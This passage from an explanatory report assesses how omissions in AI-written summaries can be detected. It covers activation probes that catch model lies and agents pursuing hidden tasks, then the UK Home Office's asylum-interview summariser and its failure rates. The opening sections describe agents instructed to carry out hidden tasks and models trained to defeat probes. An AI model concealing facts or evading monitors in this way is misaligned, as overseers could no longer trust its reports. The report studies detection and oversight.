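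A simpler method that needs only token probabilities did about as well. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to an answer admitting a lie and an answer denying one. Its median AUC over the eight versions was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

The probes had a clearer advantage in simulated agent work, where some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden task. On the largest Qwen model (397 billion parameters), the best probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a language model that read the agent's actions, when each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent steps. The probes also generally improved as models grew, unlike the text classifiers that Ashok and colleagues tested.

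### From lies to incomplete summaries

Most of this evidence concerns false statements or hidden knowledge, but a summary can be incomplete even if every line is accurate. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude "misleading but true statements" from what their probes should detect. Definitions of deception that include omission cover only some omissions. *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of long interactions between AI systems, counts an omission as concealment only if it is strategic and the information is known and material. Leaving out a patient's allergy because the model missed it or treated it as minor would not meet that definition, although the patient could be harmed just as much.

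An auditor could turn an omission into a statement by asking the model, after it writes a note, "Did you leave out anything important?" and supplying the answer "No". That answer would be a lie if the model had identified the allergy as important and detected that the note omitted it, but not if the model had missed the allergy or treated it as minor. A probe like the one from Hollinsworth and colleagues might detect the lie. They didn't test this on summaries, but an operator with access to the model's internal activity could try it on notes with planted facts.

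Even a good probe would raise many false alarms if deliberate omissions are rare. Suppose a model deliberately leaves an important fact out of 20 of 10,000 notes. For the hidden goal that was easiest to detect, the probe in *Telling FIBS* caught 94% of lies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials. At those rates, it would flag about 19 of the 20 notes and about 200 honest ones. A reviewer could check that many notes, but a flag alone would be poor grounds for accusing the model of concealment.

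A model can also be trained to defeat such readings. Dingeto therefore says the recognition test is suitable only for models that haven't been trained this way. An operator may be unable to confirm whether a model has had such training.

### Who can see the activations

Anthropic already runs production monitors on its own models that are based on tools for translating activations into text, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Its team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says the work has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which may make text-based monitoring less effective.

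OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, automated investigations and human responders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

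Most operators can't run these checks on the model they use because they rent it through an interface that accepts text and returns text, sometimes with token probabilities, while the activations stay on the vendor's computers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) grades auditors' access in a lie-detection test into levels, and a probe can use activations only at the second level and above. Ashok and colleagues call for developers to release their models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model, partly so that auditors can inspect the models' internals.

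An operator that needs internal readings can choose a model with published weights and run it on its own computers or through a research service. Al Zami and colleagues read activations remotely through such a service. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code, along with trained description models for several popular open models.

Running a second, open model on the same transcript is a weaker substitute. It can help check the summary, since *COVERAGE-TRACE* doesn't require the scoring model to be the one that wrote it. If the open model registers the allergy, the transcript was clear enough for that model, but the rented one may still have missed it.

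Operators that stay with a rented model can ask the vendor whether it monitors activations, what its monitors are designed to detect, and whether customers can see the scores. They can also do some of the diagnosis themselves by changing the input. If the allergy reappears when the transcript is shorter, the model probably lost track of it in the longer one. If it reappears when the instructions require allergies, the model probably treated it as minor. If it is still missing after both changes but the model names it correctly when asked directly, the operator should look for a conflicting instruction and then report the case to the vendor.

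## How the UK Home Office checks its asylum interview summaries

The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, uses a rented language model to summarise asylum interviews. Like most operators that rent a model, it has to judge the summaries without seeing inside the model. Ministers' answers, an inspection report and replies to freedom-of-information requests describe in some detail how it does this.

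### The tool and the people who read its summaries

Claimants explain in an interview why they fled, and a caseworker later decides whether to grant asylum. The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript so that caseworkers can learn a case, or return to one, more quickly. A separate AI tool searches the department's information on countries of origin. Both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, supplied through Microsoft, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against them.

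The caseworker has the transcript as well as the summary, whereas a recruiter with a shortlist may never see the other applicants. A fact missing from the summary therefore does harm only if the caseworker also overlooks it in the transcript. Many caseworkers will also have heard the claimant in person. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey in which 73% of caseworkers said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, also puts annual staff turnover at 42%, so some claims are likely to reach a caseworker who wasn't at the interview.

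The Home Office planned to introduce the summariser everywhere in January 2026, then moved the date to April. On 28 April, a minister still described it as not fully operational in a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Open Rights Group says the rollout to all caseworkers began in April, so most of them probably received it in the last days of April or later.

### What the 2024 pilot measured

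The Home Office tested the summariser at two of its decision-making units, in two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first phase and 45 in the second. In each phase, another 15 worked without it. Together they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before a caseworker received it. They removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The Home Office did not report the two faults separately, so the omission rate can't be calculated from the 9%.

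By their own reports, caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript. That is 32% less time, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Some caseworkers said they had saved little time because the summary gave no references to the transcript, so they had to search for the passage behind each statement. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple. References would make false statements easier to catch. They could also help caseworkers find omissions by showing which pages of the transcript the summary had not drawn on.

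Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase, and the Home Office excluded the second survey because it had six replies. The 42% who said the summary gave them the right amount of information were 11 people, and the 23% who weren't fully confident in it were six.

### What the check of decision quality could show

The Home Office also checked whether the tool had made decisions worse. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. The proportion of "sustained" decisions was similar in the two groups, and the assessors attributed none of the failures to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality.

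That conclusion applies only to summaries that specialists had already screened. The faulty 9% never reached caseworkers, so the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty summary. In live use, specialists check only a small sample of summaries.

The comparison was also too small to rule out moderate harm. The evaluation gives neither the number of decisions reviewed nor a definition of "sustained". Tuckett reports that, in the year to March 2025, Calibre assessors rated 51% of sampled asylum decisions satisfactory and 7% unsatisfactory with the wrong outcome. Even if they had reviewed all 429 pilot cases, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points in the share of satisfactory decisions, or about 6 points in wrong outcomes, so the evaluation could easily have missed a rise in wrong outcomes from 7% to 12%.

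Calibre's reliability is doubtful. For the 12 months to October 2025, inspectors calculated from its data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%. Nobody could reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers also check the technical specialists' work, and found it satisfactory in only 28% of their checks on decisions in the year to March 2025 and 38% in the year to October 2025.

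Assessors might also not recognise an omission as the tool's fault. If a summary left out an arrest and the caseworker then failed to consider it, an assessor who read the transcript could record that the caseworker had overlooked evidence. The assessor would have to compare the summary with the transcript to trace the error to the tool. Inspectors found poor assessment of relevant facts in case files from before the rollout, so another such failure would not stand out.

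More detail about the pilot may not emerge soon. In June 2026, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* that the department could withhold information about the evaluation. It accepted exemptions for the development of government policy and for information provided in confidence.

### The 203 summaries checked after the rollout

Since the rollout, specialists have marked a sample of summaries from live cases. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 of the 203 summaries checked passed and 45 failed. The figures come from Home Office replies on WhatDoTheyKnow, a public website for freedom-of-information requests. An Electronic Immigration Network article, *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, gives matching figures and dates the checks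 to between April and July 2026.

Passes and failures add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries. The most likely explanation is that specialists flagged them for a second opinion without failing them. Illingworth says that any summary that fails or is flagged goes to a second review, and that 30 of the 56 summaries reviewed a second time failed again. If specialists flagged all 19, then together with the 45 failures, 64 summaries needed a second review and eight had not yet had one. The reported figures also fit another explanation, in which specialists flagged only 11, making 56 with the failures, and the other eight had no result for some other reason.

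The failure rate depends on how the 19 are counted:

| What counts as a failure | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the first review | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| Failed the first review, leaving out the 19 | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| Did not pass the first review | 64 of 203 | 32% |
| Failed the second review | 30 of 203 | 15% |

The 22% and 15% can't be added together, because most or all of the 30 summaries counted in the 15% had already failed once. The 15% could rise to 19% if eight summaries were still waiting for review and all of them failed. The second review also shows how much specialists disagree, since 26 of the 56 summaries sent back did not fail again.

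Open Rights Group calls both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. If the pilot's specialists read about 334 summaries, one for each case logged, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 9% and 22%. But the pilot's specialists removed summaries for missing information, and the live checks have no such rule. Under the pilot's standard, the later rate might have been even higher, or it might have been lower if the live specialists failed some accurate and complete summaries for being unhelpful. The comparison is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the summaries got worse.

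### How far the sample can be generalised

If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval for the 22% failure rate runs from about 17% to 28%. That is precise enough to show that failures are common, but much too imprecise to compare groups of claimants. For example, if 20 of the summaries concerned one nationality and four of those failed, the interval for that nationality would run from about 6% to 44%.

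Open Rights Group's criticism that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries rests on an estimate. Illingworth cites an average of 17,515 cases a month, which makes about 70,000 over four months:

203 / (4 × 17,515) ≈ 0.29%

The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, and 70,000 may be well above the true number. The tool was not yet fully operational on 28 April, so it may have written few summaries in the first of the four months. The backlog of claims awaiting a first decision had also fallen below 50,000 in November 2025, according to Tuckett. If the tool wrote 35,000 summaries, the specialists checked about 0.6% of them. The interval would hardly change, because it depends on the number of summaries checked and very little on the share.

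How they chose the summaries matters far more. Open Rights Group calls the process "dip sampling", which doesn't necessarily mean random selection. If specialists concentrated on summaries that caseworkers had queried, the 22% is too high. If they avoided long or complicated interviews, it is probably too low. The effect can be large:

| Chance that a failing summary entered the sample, compared with any other summary | Failure rate among all summaries |
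|---|---|
| Half as high | 36% |
| The same | 22% |
| Twice as high | 12% |
| Five times as high | 5% |

Each rate comes from dividing the sample's ratio of failures to other summaries, 45 to 158, by the number in the first column. Without knowing how the sample was selected, we can be certain only that specialists failed at least 45 live summaries. This matters because a caseworker could have used any of them. The Home Office could settle the question by publishing the selection method and the number of summaries written. If the selection was not random, it could choose the next 200 at random with the same effort.

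### A score for missing facts that can't fail a summary

The specialists mark each summary against five criteria. One criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. According to the Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. A low relevance score is not among the listed reasons for failing a summary.

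Suppose a claimant says that police arrested her twice and that she was tortured the second time. A summary that describes only the first arrest is consistent with the interview and could still help a caseworker remember which case this is, so it could pass even with a very low relevance score. A specialist might instead fail it as not useful because it omits the torture, so the 45 failures may well include some serious omissions. But the number of failures doesn't show how many, and the 139 passes may include others.

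The rule makes more sense if caseworkers use the summary only as a guide to the transcript, as the Home Office maintains, because gaps in the summary matter less if they then read the transcript in full. Even so, the gap most likely to affect a decision is a fact that the caseworker doesn't know to look for.

The department could improve its checks without any new marking. It could publish the relevance scores for all 203 summaries, including those that passed. It could also decide to fail any summary with a low relevance score, then apply that rule to the existing forms to see how many passes would become fails. The results would only be as reliable as the marking, and EIN notes that Open Rights Group found the exact procedure for failing a summary unclear.

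### Seven reports in four months

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth argues that this count is better evidence of how well the inbox works than of how good the summaries are, and simple arithmetic supports that view. Even if the tool had written only 10,000 summaries and one in ten was faulty, caseworkers would have reported about one in 140 of the faulty ones.

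The number may be low for several reasons. A caseworker who trusts a summary won't notice what it lacks, and one who finds the missing fact in the transcript has already solved the immediate problem and may not report it. Writing a report also takes time. In Tuckett's survey, which predates the rollout, 86% of caseworkers disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% said senior managers put the quantity of their work first. The inbox is a reasonable way to collect examples, but the Home Office can't treat a low number of reports as evidence that the summaries are good.

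### The person who knows what is missing

Claimants know better than anyone what they said at the interview. They may correct the interview record, but Illingworth points out that they never see the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August 2026 that the department doesn't specifically tell claimants it has used AI.

The Home Office says it treats the summariser like its other internal tools. Its written answer *Asylum*, from April 2026, says that the department does not give claimants details of its processes or tools and that AI has not changed this. The summary is also an internal note, not evidence, and the claimant can still challenge the decision. Sending claimants every summary would take time, since many would need a translation or a lawyer's help.

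*Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned from barristers, takes the opposite view. The barristers consider the safeguards against inaccuracy inadequate, and argue that denying people the chance to correct an inaccurate summary of their personal data may breach data protection law. No court has endorsed this opinion in a case about the summariser. Whatever the legal position, if a claimant isn't shown the summary and the refusal letter doesn't mention a fact from their interview, they can't tell whether the summary omitted it, the caseworker overlooked it, or the caseworker read it and gave it no weight.

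The Home Office could show a random sample of claimants and their lawyers the summaries of their interviews and ask what important facts are missing. A specialist could then check each answer against the transcript. Claimants have an interest in calling every detail important, so someone else would have to judge how important each omission is.

This check could also uncover facts missing from the transcript, which comparing a summary with its transcript can't reveal. Tuckett found cases in which caseworkers asked applicants to keep their answers short or didn't properly explore important facts, at a time when the standard interview lasted two hours.

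### The Home Office's defence and its critics

The Home Office's main defence is that a person still decides every claim. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes first. The department's quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. In October 2026 a spokesperson told the magazine WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions, and that the department regularly monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026).

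If caseworkers read every transcript carefully, an incomplete summary should rarely change a decision. Illingworth doubts that they do, because the 23 minutes saved in the pilot came from the time spent reviewing transcripts. On this view, the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. A more favourable explanation is that people read a long document faster when they already know the outline. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and none of the 11 whom the Home Office interviewed thought it had influenced their decisions. But people are often unaware of such influence, and self-reported times can't show whether anyone skipped pages.

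The quality checks also don't show whether caseworkers catch important facts missing from a summary. Assessors routinely sample about 2% of decisions and judge whether the caseworker considered the evidence, mostly from what the caseworker wrote. They don't assess the summary itself. A more direct test would be to give caseworkers copies of closed cases with summaries that omit a known important fact, and count how many still find it in the transcript.

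Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. It objects that the department has refused to release the prompts, has given conflicting accounts of training and testing, and has not entered the tools in the government's public register of algorithms. According to Illingworth, the Home Office says that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. It has ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are still at an early stage.

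The group also campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, so its choice of evidence should be treated with some care. Its briefing says the summaries have no quality assurance, but the same list of findings cites error rates from the Home Office's sampling. It would be fairer to say that most summaries reach caseworkers unchecked. EIN also reports the group's finding that monthly asylum decisions have fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. These figures cast doubt on the promised efficiency, but they don't show that the tool slowed anyone down, because staffing, priorities and the number of waiting claims also changed. The group's central evidence is stronger, because the Home Office itself counted the 45 failures.

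### Inspections and evaluations still to come

No independent inspection of the summariser or new Home Office evaluation appears to have been published by early December 2026. Tuckett's report came out in June but used evidence from 2025, when only six of the 252 caseworkers surveyed had tried the summariser. The report's finding that effectiveness and reliability "were varied" was about the policy search tool.

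The inspector may return to the subject. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for 2027, but would not confirm any topics. In late August, ICIBI's *Current inspections* (2026) listed no inspection of the AI tools. It did list an inspection of how refusals are reviewed before an appeal, which might find cases where a caseworker overlooked evidence.

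Any new evaluation will also have to specify which model it tested. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. WIRED reported that the tools use GPT-4, but GPT-4o appears in Open Rights Group's documents, so it isn't clear whether the Home Office will have to switch models. If it switches, the results for the 203 summaries will apply to a version that caseworkers no longer use.
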